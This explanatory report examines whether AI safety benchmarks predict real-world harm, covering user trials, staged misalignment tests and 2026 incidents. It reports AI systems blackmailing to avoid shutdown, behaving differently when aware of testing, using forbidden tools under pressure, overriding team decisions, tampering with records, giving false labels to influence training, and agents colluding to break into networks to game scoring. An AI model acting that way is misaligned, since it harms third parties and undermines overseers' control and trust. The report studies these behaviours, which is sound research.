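Counting bad replies does not measure harm, and benchmark designers usually leave that measurement to others. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) compares how models treat users in 48,540 simulated conversations but leaves the link to users' outcomes to future research.

Randomized trials can provide part of the link between test scores and use. Researchers assign each person a tool at random, so a later difference between the groups is unlikely to come from existing differences between the people in them.

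In a German trial, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025, *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*) asked 600 people without medical careers to read a real patient's description of symptoms and choose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and treatment at home. The participants then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app, and chose again. The table shows the percentage who chose correctly before and after the advice.

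| Right answer | With Ada | With ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency care | 63.6% → 81.8% | 68.2% → 90.9% |
| See a doctor | 82.8% → 83.4% | 83.8% → 85.7% |
| Treat at home | 13.1% → 36.9% | 16.3% → 8.1% |
| All cases | 53.2% → 64.5% | 54.8% → 54.2% |

Ada solved 19 of the 27 cases (70%) on its own. People who saw its advice improved but did not reach that score, partly because most kept their first answer. ChatGPT's advice made no difference overall.

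The tools' ranking depended on how severe the cases were. In emergencies, 20 of 22 people chose correctly after ChatGPT's advice and 18 of 22 after Ada's. A test made up only of emergencies would have put ChatGPT slightly ahead, though chance could easily explain a gap of two people. Over all the cases, Ada led by ten percentage points. People who changed their minds after ChatGPT's advice mostly became more cautious, which helps in an emergency but leads people to see a doctor when they could treat themselves at home.

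An earlier test of the tools without users pointed to the same weakness. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* concluded that the language models of the time were no help in deciding whether symptoms needed medical care at all. A buyer would therefore have learned more from separate results for each kind of case than from a single total score.

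The trial is still weak evidence about rankings in general. It compared only two tools, and the researchers chose Ada because it was among the best apps in earlier tests, so the trial included no low-ranked app. The participants read about someone else's symptoms and saw only a screen of advice that the researchers had obtained for them, so they could not ask a follow-up question or leave out an important symptom.

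### High scores and small effects in the laboratory

Two trials of AI assistance in biology compared people who had AI with people who did not. Neither compared one model with another, because participants with AI could switch between several. The trials therefore test whether high benchmark scores translate into large effects, but not whether models rank the same way in use as they do on benchmarks.

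Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices with AI to novices with only the internet on eight sets of difficult problems that people could solve at a computer. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Yet the models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, so a model's own benchmark score often overestimated what these users achieved with it.

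The effect was smaller when people had to do the work by hand. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, followed 153 novices through eight weeks of laboratory tasks. They chose the models for their high scores on biology benchmarks, including one on which the leading model had outscored 94% of expert virologists. Of the 77 novices with AI, four (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 (6.6%) who had only the internet.

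AI may still have helped. The novices with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, although none of these differences was statistically clear in the full group. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so a modest benefit and no benefit are both plausible. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27% of the novices with AI to complete the sequence and 12% of those without it.

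Hong and colleagues suggest that novices could not always recognise a wrong answer or ask for what they needed. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching.

Few trials compare models, because a comparison takes many participants and much of their time. If 5% of novices succeeded with one model and 10% with another, researchers would need about 430 people per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference (with a two-sided 5% significance test). Hong and colleagues had 77 people in their AI group, and each was due to attend 39 four-hour sessions.

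The models also change during a trial. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out during the laboratory trial, and participants with AI could use them from then on. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises treating a single trial as evidence about one combination of system, users and task. By that standard, these results describe novices using the models of mid-2025, and newer models or experienced biologists might produce different results.

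Field studies can also check whether a system's errors harm patients. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) describes a study of an AI system that advised clinicians at 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya. The system gave harmful recommendations in 7.8% of encounters, and clinicians followed them at least partly in 59% of those, or about 4.6% of all encounters. A follow-up review found no patient who was harmed as a result.

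A benchmark that graded only the advice would have recorded a failure rate of 7.8%, but there were no known injuries. The strength of that evidence depends on the number of patients. By the rule of three, no injuries among 100 patients whose clinicians followed bad advice would still be compatible with a true injury rate of about 3%. The figures also come from clinics where a trained person stood between the system and the patient, and people who consult a chatbot at home rarely have such a person.

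## Case reports: staged extreme scenarios and recorded incidents

In the Kenyan clinics, a clinician could ignore the AI system's bad advice. An AI agent that sends emails or changes files itself often has nobody checking it, so its failures can reach other people directly. The failures that worry developers most, such as sabotage and blackmail, are also too rare to show up reliably in a sample of ordinary use. Researchers therefore put a model in a simulated crisis, give it the means to do harm, and count how often it does.

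### The blackmail experiments of 2025

Anthropic ran the best-known tests of this kind in 2025. Models from several developers took harmful actions in simulated workplaces, including blackmailing a user to avoid a shutdown. Other scenarios involved corporate espionage and murder. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) followed up with new scenarios in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. They call their results early warning signs and stress that none of the cases happened in the real world.

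The original blackmail and espionage scenarios no longer separate models well. In a rerun described in *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), the models clearly refused to take part in espionage. They refused or hedged in the blackmail scenario, and the hedged responses were often apparent refusals cut off by a length limit. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that it has fully removed the blackmail behaviour from newer models.

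Most models would now tie at zero in a ranking based on these scenarios, and a zero may partly reflect a model's awareness that it is being tested. Lynch and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test.

### PropensityBench

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test with a simpler choice. An agent in a simulated workplace has a job it could complete with either of two tools. One is safe, and the other does something dangerous in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or "self-proliferation", which covers an AI copying itself or gathering resources without permission. The agent's instructions forbid the dangerous tool and describe the harm it would do.

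Every correct call to the safe tool returns an error and an explanation that the agent did not cause it, so the agent can finish the job only by using the dangerous tool. If the agent avoids that tool, it receives up to 12 messages from increasingly senior senders. These messages increase the pressure, for example with a closer deadline, looming bankruptcy or a threat to replace the agent. A model's score is the share of scenarios in which it uses the dangerous tool at any point.

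Across 12 models, the average score was 18.6% without pressure and 46.9% with it. When the researchers gave the dangerous tool a harmless-sounding name but kept the warning about its consequences, the average under pressure rose to 64.2%. The table shows six of the models, with their ranks among all 12 in brackets.

| Model | No pressure | Pressure, alarming tool name | Pressure, harmless tool name |
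|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% (1) | 10.5% (1) | 40.3% (1) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% (2) | 12.2% (2) | 47.1% (2) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% (3) | 77.8% (11) | 78.6% (9) |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% (6) | 15.8% (3) | 59.3% (5) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% (10) | 79.0% (12) | 84.3% (12) |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% (12) | 75.2% (10) | 80.0% (10) |

All 12 models date from 2024 or 2025, so the scores provide little information about the systems on sale now. They are still useful for seeing how a more severe test affects a ranking.

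The rankings with and without pressure have a Spearman's rho of 0.64. Most of the disagreement comes from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which fell from third place without pressure to eleventh with it. Excluding that model raises rho to 0.87. Changing the tool's name had less effect on the order (rho of 0.93). A buyer who saw only the results without pressure would have correctly preferred o3 or Claude Sonnet 4, but would not have known that Gemini 2.0 Flash does much worse than either under pressure.

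The ratios between scores were much less stable. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the dangerous tool 17 times as often as o3 without pressure, 7.5 times as often under pressure, and about twice as often when the tool had a harmless name. A buyer could not infer from any of these ratios how much more harm Gemini 2.5 Pro would do in use, where safe tools usually work.

The order of the models also varies by kind of danger, which the overall ranking doesn't show. Under pressure, with the alarming names, Claude Sonnet 4 did better than o3 in biology (3.7% versus 6.7%) but worse in self-proliferation (21.2% versus 8.8%).

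Pressure may not account for the whole rise in the scores, because the models under pressure also had more chances to fail. A model with a constant 2.2% chance of failing at each of 13 stages (the start and 12 messages) would fail at least once in about 25% of scenarios if the chances were independent. The chances probably aren't independent, since a model that resists once is likely to resist again, but repetition alone could easily produce o3's 10.5%. Sehwag and colleagues found that more than 90% of GPT-4o's dangerous choices came immediately after a pressure message, which suggests that the messages had an effect. A comparison with 12 neutral messages would show how large that effect was.

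### Answering and acting

Sehwag and colleagues also asked the 12 models whether they were allowed to use the dangerous tools. The models correctly said no in more than 99% of cases on average, but under pressure they used the tools in 10.5% to 79.0% of scenarios. A questionnaire on the same rules would have shown almost no difference between the models.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that this kind of gap should be expected. Many safety benchmarks describe a situation in a few sentences and ask the model what it would do. An agent in the same situation receives different inputs, can take different actions, sees the results, and processes information differently.

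In one example, a questionnaire tells the model that its developer will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then asks whether it will. An agent at work might have to gather the same facts from an email about a product launch, mixed in with lunch plans and a fire-safety policy. It might never notice that it had a choice, and if it did, it could do many things besides answer yes or no.

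Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and say it is still an open question whether a model's questionnaire answers predict its actions as an agent. Their argument concerns questionnaires, so it doesn't count directly against PropensityBench, in which models act through simulated tools. Part of it still applies, because PropensityBench also names the forbidden option for the model. An agent in real use may have to find a harmful shortcut on its own, and the models that most often take an obvious shortcut may not be the ones that search hardest for a hidden one.

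### Scenarios revised until a model fails

Another objection is that researchers may revise their scenarios until models misbehave. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, tested 23 models in 11 simulated settings. In one setting, an assistant that sorts a chief executive's messages could suppress a message recommending that the company stop using the assistant. The first versions of the tests typically produced no bad behaviour, so the researchers revised them until some appeared. They believe this is common in such research and note that the 2025 blackmail study listed its own revisions.

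Revising a scenario until one model fails can distort a ranking. Suppose models A and B each fail on one in 20 possible versions of a scenario, but on different versions. Researchers try versions on A until one makes it fail, then give that version to B. A fails every time and B probably passes, so B ranks far ahead, although the two models are equally safe across all the versions.

As precautions, Järviniemi and colleagues tested each revision under randomly chosen conditions, not just those most likely to cause a failure, and chose the models for these trials at random. They also focused on how much a change in the scenario alters a model's behaviour rather than on how often the model misbehaves. Even so, they are more confident in their findings about individual models than in comparisons between models.

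They measure such changes in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The choice of measure can change which model looks more sensitive. In PropensityBench, pressure raised Qwen 3 8B's score by more percentage points than o3's (17.4 versus 8.3), but o3's odds of choosing the dangerous tool rose about fivefold, while Qwen's roughly doubled.

Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by their 2026 results, partly because they developed their scenarios on particular models. The table compares five models on three of the tests. In the first, a research agent objects to an experiment that its team has approved, and the researchers counted how often the agent blocked or altered the work without permission. In the second, a company founder wants help hiding a payment from investors, and they counted how often the model tampered with the records. In the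 third, they asked models to label records in which another model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and told them in the prompt that an accurate label would help train future models not to refuse.

| Model | Overrode its team | Tampered with records | Gave a false label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 of 20 runs | 1 of 20 runs | 74.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 11.1% |
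| DeepSeek V4 | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 12.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 11 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 14.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 1.1% |

Claude Opus 4.8 did best of the five models on the first two tests and worst on labelling, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did worst at respecting its team's decision and best at labelling. These results may partly reflect real differences in what the models object to, but they probably also reflect the test design, because the researchers developed the experiment scenario largely on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 and chose records for the labelling test that involved issues Claude models tend to care about.

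Twenty runs are also too few to rank the models. With 5 failures in 20 runs, the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.8's true failure rate is 11% to 47%, which includes the observed rates of both GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4.

### The case for provoking failures

Researchers have few ways to study a rare failure other than provoking it. If they wait for it to happen in ordinary use, it may do real damage first. A staged scenario can produce the same behaviour in an afternoon, and developers can use the record to design safeguards.

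Staging also lets researchers test causes, because they can rerun a scenario with one fact changed, which they cannot do with a real incident. When Lynch and colleagues reversed the prompt in the labelling test, so that an accurate label would help preserve the refusals, Claude Opus 4.8's false labels fell from 74.4% to 3.3%. The records and the correct label had not changed, so the model evidently chose labels partly for their effect on training.

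Järviniemi and colleagues accept searching for a failure when the aim is only to show that a model's safeguards can fail. This reasoning supports tests that establish that a behaviour exists or identify what triggers it. It doesn't help a buyer who wants to know which model misbehaves most, because the results depend on how hard the researchers searched for each model's weaknesses.

### Incidents in 2026

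In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let outside investigators examine the records, and they published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

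Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. The hacking benchmark's designers did not intend this, but they estimate that it affects 30% to 40% of the targets. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the benchmark scored their work. Their written reasoning shows that they knew the attack went beyond their assignment.

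METR's account is limited in scope because OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered, and the seven questions the investigators agreed on with OpenAI did not include how the behaviour arose in training. The records were so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read them, and they expect that some of the agents' errors remain.

Defense One's *Anthropic confirms its AI breached 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic then examined 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' networks. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) explains that Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the real internet.

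On 9 October, Anthropic reported more unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* (Ghaffary, 2026) lists submitting forms, getting around access restrictions and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, which their system flagged as spam. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026), Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to persistence, meaning that when Claude could not finish a task as instructed, it worked around the obstacle instead of stopping.

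### Whether the staged tests foresaw the incidents

PropensityBench came close to the kind of behaviour seen in the OpenAI agents with impossible tasks. Its agents face a similar choice between a safe route that doesn't work and a forbidden one that does. In both cases, many agents took the forbidden route although they knew it was forbidden. The blackmail scenario was a poorer guide to the July attack, because the agents in that attack were trying to pass a test rather than avoid a shutdown.

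This is only modest support for PropensityBench as a forecast. The benchmark covers 50 dangerous capabilities, so almost any incident would resemble some of its scenarios, and its results did not indicate which scenario would happen first. It also tests one agent at a time, whereas hundreds of agents organised the attack on Hugging Face together. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), one of the investigators says the incident surprised them despite years of research on such risks.

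The tests did not forecast how often such behaviour would happen, and the incident provides no single rate to compare with their results. METR looked at 533 agents that had spent at least four hours on the message board when the attack began, and more than 90% of them joined it. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of the total. The agents also recruited one another, so one could reasonably count the attack as one event instead of 700. PropensityBench's average of 46.9% falls between the two percentages and does not forecast either.

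Public rankings also could not have identified the model most involved, because about 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal OpenAI research model that the company did not intend to release. About 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but that doesn't show it was the safer of the two, because the share depends on how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched. PropensityBench ranked o3 first, but that result did not cover OpenAI's later models, and a reader who took it as a sign that they would also be the safest would have been misled.

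These incidents also took place under conditions most users never encounter. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests, and Anthropic (2026) says the models in its July cases ran without the standard safeguards of its released products.

### Why incident counts cannot rank developers

It is tempting to rank developers by the number of incidents they report, since these at least happened outside a simulation. But the number depends on how much a developer's systems do and how many of their failures come to light, as well as on how safe the systems are:

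reported incidents = incidents per task × tasks × share found and disclosed

Suppose developer A reports 20 incidents and developer B reports 5. A's agents carried out 10 million tasks, and A found and disclosed 80% of their incidents. B's agents carried out 1 million tasks, and B found and disclosed 20%. Each developer then had 25 incidents in all, so A reported four times as many incidents as B even though its rate was a tenth of B's (2.5 per million tasks, compared with 25).

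The share of incidents that developers find can change suddenly. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (2026) reports that Anthropic began reviewing its records in July, after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The earliest break-ins by Claude dated from April. A count made in June would therefore have shown none, and a developer that never reviewed its records would still count none. Ranking developers by such counts would penalise those that search most thoroughly.

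*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with driverless cars. US regulators require companies to report certain crashes, but the reports can be incomplete or duplicated, and they don't include how far each company's cars drove. A company with more cars on the road tends to report more crashes even if its cars are safer.

Researchers can make a better comparison if they know the mileage. Lin and colleagues cite a study that compared the crash rate of Waymo's taxis over 7.14 million miles without a human driver with benchmarks for human drivers. Such a comparison works only if the human drivers faced similar roads and conditions, and if both sets of records count the same kinds of crash. Deaths and other severe outcomes are so rare that comparing them reliably requires hundreds of millions of miles.

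AI developers have published few comparable denominators, and those few are hard to use. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs, and a later one covered 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many. Dividing the same handful of break-ins by the larger number would make them look thousands of times rarer. The right denominator is the number of runs connected to the internet, because a model could break into a real network only in those runs, and neither total is limited to them.

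A rule US officials announced in October may make disclosure more even. Ghaffary reports that AI companies must now notify affected parties and address security incidents involving their models. That would make it easier to count incidents, but not the tasks. Developers hold most of the data on tasks, and Lin and colleagues point out that, for operators in general, the organisation with the best data may also have an interest in the result.

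## Design: building and reporting a ranking whose claims can be checked

Without comparable records of use, benchmark designers can rarely show that a ranking holds outside the test. They can still show how they got from test results to the ranking, and state in advance what evidence would count against it. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that few do so. Of these, 166 (79%) relied mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates. Only 36 distinguished levels of harm, and just 14 of those justified the levels, for example by citing earlier research or industry standards. Nearly all the benchmarks (94%) acknowledged uncertainty, but typically in a disclaimer.

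### Weighting failures by exposure

The review accounts for exposure by multiplying each category's failure rate by that category's prevalence among real user queries. The table applies this method to Claude 3 Haiku, using failure rates from AIR-Bench and prevalences from WildChat.

| Category | Failure rate | Queries per 100,000 | Estimated failures per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 50 | 1.1 |
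| Hate and toxicity | 4.9% | 140 | 6.9 |
| Violence and extremism | 15.2% | 790 | 120 |
| Sexual content | 19.4% | 5,930 | 1,150 |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. The table in the main text swaps the failure rates and results of the last two categories, so violence and extremism appears to cause 1,150 failures instead of 120. The table's numbers also contradict the formula, since 19.4% of 790 is about 153. A company that relied on this table would prepare for the wrong kind of failure. The corrected estimates still assume that a model fails as often on users' own queries as on AIR-Bench's, which may be more extreme.

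Weighting by prevalence reverses the order of two models in the paper's data, as it did earlier with invented figures. Averaged over the four categories, Claude 3 Opus failed 14.9% of requests and Llama 3 8B failed 17.1%. With the weighting, Opus fails about 2,000 times per 100,000 queries and Llama about 1,370 times, because Opus failed more of the sexual requests (31.2% against 19.8%), which are by far the most common. Among all 20 models, the weighting moves Opus from third place to fifth.

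The weighted total also gives a sexual story the same weight as advice to an extremist. Suppose a failure in any of the other three categories counts as much as w sexual ones. Opus's total is then 1,850 + 150w and Llama's is 1,174 + 193w, so Opus moves ahead, with the lower total, once w reaches 16. Designers who publish a weighted total should also publish this threshold, so that readers who prefer different weights can see whether those weights would change the order.

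Weighting by exposure can also make a safety ranking mostly reflect how widely each model is used. In the paper's trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated potential harm in conversations about suicide attempts was about 14 times Claude Sonnet 5's. Both models fell below the standard for a good answer 12.5% of the time. The totals differ because GPT-5.6 Sol was estimated to have about 20 times as many of these conversations. Its estimated potential harm per conversation was about 30% lower than Claude's. A health agency deciding where to intervene first needs the total, but a parent choosing a chatbot needs the figure per conversation.

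Converting a failure rate into an amount of harm requires more numbers, each of which adds uncertainty. The paper estimates what GPT-4 Turbo's copyright failures would cost a platform with 1,000 daily users. It multiplies a 0.6% failure rate by the share of queries that are adversarial (1%), the share of infringements that lead to a lawsuit (0.2%), 3.65 million queries a year and a typical award of $31,591. The result is about $14,000 a year, which the paper rounds to $10,000. But the typical award is a midpoint on a logarithmic scale, and a few huge awards pull the average far above it. If awards follow a bell curve on that scale, with the spread the paper reports, the average award and the expected cost are both about 13 times higher.

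### An instrument for comparisons only

A designer can avoid these estimates by claiming less. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) describes SimpleAudit, a tool for organisations that have to compare models before a suitable benchmark exists. The paper's example is a Norwegian public agency choosing a model to run on its own computers.

SimpleAudit uses three models. An auditor plays the user for several turns, the target (the model under test) replies, and a judge grades the conversation from 0, a critical failure, to 4. The target's score is its average grade, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. SimpleAudit also reports the critical rate, the share of scenarios graded 0, because a good average can hide severe failures. The scenarios, grading rules, auditor, judge, settings and number of reruns stay fixed for every target. If any of them changes, the new scores are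 not comparable with the old ones.

Since there are no correct answers to compare the scores with, Gautam and colleagues check three other things.

The first check is whether the scores separate models with a known difference in safety. They compared three Qwen models with copies altered to remove the tendency to refuse. The chance that a random run of the original outscored a random run of its altered copy (AUROC) was between 0.89 and 1.00, where 0.5 would mean the scores didn't separate the two. This check is necessary but easy, because these pairs differ much more than the models buyers choose between.

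Next, they checked whether the scores depended more on the target than on the auditor or the judge. They measured this with partial η², which for each factor is

partial η² = variation due to the factor / (that variation + unexplained variation)

The measured effect was 0.52 for the target, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge, so the target mattered most. These values add up to more than 1, so they are not shares of the total variation. After conversion to shares, the target accounts for roughly 38% of it.

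The last check was whether the scores were stable. For the unaltered models, a single run's score for a scenario typically differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points, and a nine-run average differed from it by 0.9 points. The smaller gap is little evidence that the scores are stable, because any nine of the ten runs make up most of the ten-run average, and the gap would be about a ninth of the single-run gap whatever the data were. If the runs are independent, a ten-run average is typically about 2.8 points from the average that unlimited runs would give.

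A weak auditor doesn't press the models hard enough to reveal their faults, while one that can break every model is useful for finding faults but bad for ranking, because the scores end up too close together. With GPT-5 as the auditor, the scores of the unaltered models clustered near the bottom. The choice of judge also matters. The smallest local judge passed, or rated as minor, 44% of the failures that GPT-5 rated critical or serious, compared with about 10% for the two larger local judges.

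Gautam and colleagues also applied the three checks to Petri, which scores conversations on 38 dimensions. "Concerning" passed, but "unprompted bizarre behaviour" failed because it did not separate two of the three original models from their altered copies. A team has to choose its dimension before seeing the results, because choosing afterwards would let it favour almost any model.

### What the agency would learn

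Gautam and colleagues then compared two model families, Borealis and Google's Gemma 3, on 36 Norwegian scenarios. The table shows Borealis's result minus Gemma's, in percentage points. A positive difference in score or a negative difference in critical rate favours Borealis.

| Parameters | Score, all scenarios | Critical rate, all scenarios | Score, language scenarios | Critical rate, language scenarios |
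|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | +0.8 | −2.5 | −1.2 | +3.8 |
| 4 billion | +14.2 | −23.9 | +4.1 | −7.5 |
| 12 billion | +7.0 | −4.7 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| 27 billion | +6.0 | −7.5 | +1.6 | +3.8 |

Overall, Borealis did better at every size, although the gap between the smallest models could be chance. Among the largest models, it led by 6 points, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 11 points that counts only the variation between reruns. On the language scenarios, the largest Borealis model had the better average but more critical failures, so the safer choice depends on which measure the agency cares about. That model was still far from good, scoring 43.7 out of 100 overall and failing critically in 15.3% of cases.

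The choice of scenarios can matter more than the choice of measure. In a separate comparison, Gemma 3 12B beat the smaller Qwen3.5 4B on Norwegian scenarios by 38 to 23 but lost on English ones by 24 to 68. Some of the topics differed in the English scenarios, and the judge was a Qwen model, so language may not explain the whole reversal.

With everything else fixed, the tool's users may claim only that one model scored higher than another, that the difference was concentrated in certain categories, that a difference in critical rates crossed a threshold the user had set, or that the result depended on the judge. Gautam and colleagues rule out claims of universal safety, complete coverage of hazards, legal compliance and certification for deployment.

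The researchers ran the three checks on eight scenarios but compared Borealis and Gemma on 36. By their own rule, a new set of scenarios counts as a new instrument, so the comparison needs another round of checks.

### Scoring the ways a benchmark can mislead

A sound benchmark can still lead to a bad decision if developers train on its questions or buyers misread its charts. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* lists 57 such problems and 196 precautions against them. Its scoring system, BenchRisk, scores benchmarks on the precautions taken.

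Experts gave each problem a severity between 0 and 1. Its likelihood starts at 1 and falls with each relevant precaution. For example, developers who can run a benchmark as often as they like can tune a model to it, and the experts gave this problem a severity of 0.8. AILuminate restricts such runs, which the experts judged to cut the likelihood by 70%, to 0.3. The remaining risk is 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.24, so AILuminate gets 0.8 − 0.24, or 0.56 points. WinoGrande, a language benchmark without this restriction, gets no points for this problem.

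BenchRisk groups the problems into five dimensions and rescales the score for each to a maximum of 100. AILuminate had the highest average of the 26 benchmarks, 74. Its lowest score was 51, for how completely it covers its subject. AILuminate's prototype averaged 41, and BBQ averaged 49. BBQ scored 0 for longevity, largely because anyone can download its questions.

AILuminate's lead over other benchmarks may be partly an artefact. At least one BenchRisk author also worked on AILuminate, and the list of problems began with those that AILuminate's developers had met while building it. BenchRisk acknowledges that this may favour the benchmarks scored first. Also, when five scorers rated BBQ separately, their agreement was only moderate (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

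BenchRisk has the same gap as the benchmarks it scores, because it counts precautions rather than wrong decisions. The paper did compare longevity scores with how quickly models mastered seven benchmarks, but seven were too few for a conclusion. Its list of precautions is more useful to designers as a checklist than its scores are to buyers as a ranking. The list also shows that designers face a trade-off over secrecy. Keeping questions secret makes a benchmark last longer, but it prevents outsiders from rerunning the test to check a result, which they can do with SimpleAudit's open scenarios.

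### Deciding in advance what counts as agreement

None of these methods tests whether a ranking holds in use. To test that, a designer has to compare the ranking with outcomes, and should decide beforehand how much agreement is enough. Otherwise almost any positive correlation can be reported as success.

*RehearsalBench* (Siddiqui and Perera, 2026) is an example from outside safety. Language models forecast how changes such as extra evening staff or an AI voice agent would affect simulated bank call centres. They were also tested against the measured effects of 33 real changes at organisations including government call centres and software teams. Siddiqui and Perera disguised the real cases so that models would not recall the results. They fixed five criteria on 29 October, the day before the benchmark runs began, and then compared how 12 models ranked on the simulated and real changes.

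| Criterion | Needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman's rho | At least 0.6 | 0.92 |
| Lower end of its 95% interval | Above 0 | 0.50 |
| Lowest rho after leaving out one source of real changes | At least 0.4 | 0.73 |
| Lowest rho after leaving out one model | At least 0.4 | 0.90 |
| Evidence that the models differ at all on real changes | p below 0.2 | p = 0.07 |

The rho threshold of 0.6 is strict, since two unrelated rankings of 12 models would reach it only about one time in 50. The p-value threshold of 0.2 is much weaker. The result of 0.07 means that the real changes only partly separated the models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell from second place on the benchmark to fifth on the real changes, among models with nearly equal scores.

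The test was also less independent than it appears from the table. Siddiqui and Perera disclose that they already had the benchmark results when they settled the final list of 33 changes on 2 November. The most influential source was a US bank whose records they had also used to validate the simulator, and leaving out its two changes lowered rho to 0.73. The interval is too narrow because it was calculated as if the benchmark ranking were exact. Part of the agreement may also reflect how well the models judged their own uncertainty rather than how accurately they predicted effects.

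Even so, readers can see how the test could have failed. It also compared the benchmark with rival rankings. The benchmark correctly identified which of two models was better at forecasting real changes in 89% of pairs, whereas ranking the models by price did so in 67%. Tests of a safety benchmark should include a similar comparison, because a buyer gains little from the benchmark if price or general capability predicts incidents equally well.

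Siddiqui and Perera treat neighbouring models as different only if the 95% interval for the gap between them excludes zero. Seven of their nine fully ranked models chose plans of similar value, so a list numbered from one to seven would have exaggerated the differences. Grouping tied models into tiers avoids this, but designers need to check every pair within a tier, because model A may be indistinguishable from model B, and B from model C, even though A is clearly better than C.

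### What official guidance asks for

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) includes a safety chapter for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. The Commission can enforce the Act's rules for these models from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

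The code expects evaluations to have external validity, so that results can serve as a proxy for a model's behaviour outside the test. Developers may show this by, for example, documenting the test environment, how it differs from real use and how varied it is. None of these examples involves comparing scores with outcomes, so a developer could describe the differences accurately without learning whether they change the models' ranking.

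Under the code, a developer may also treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, for a particular risk, if three conditions hold. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the harm to happen, and know of no other difference between the models that would materially increase the risk. Higher benchmark scores here indicate a more dangerous model, so the new model must also score no higher than the reference on any relevant benchmark, apart from negligible or harmless differences. The developer must leave a safety margin for measurement error.

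Requiring this on every benchmark is a form of dominance, so a good result on one test can't make up for a bad result on another. This is sounder than comparing averages, though it covers only the situations tested. The code also has a stricter requirement for its reference model than AILuminate does, because the risk from that model has to be acceptable. However, if the reference model was already on the market when the Commission published the code, the developer only has to have enough information about it and no reasonable grounds to think its risk is unacceptable.

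American guidance is also voluntary. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, invited comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft that aims to make evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible. In a companion report, NIST tested statistical methods on 22 models and three benchmarks. It separates accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from "generalized accuracy", which is accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, notes that the two can differ and need different calculations. The distinction helps a designer show that model A would beat model B on more questions of the same kind, but not that A is safer in use.

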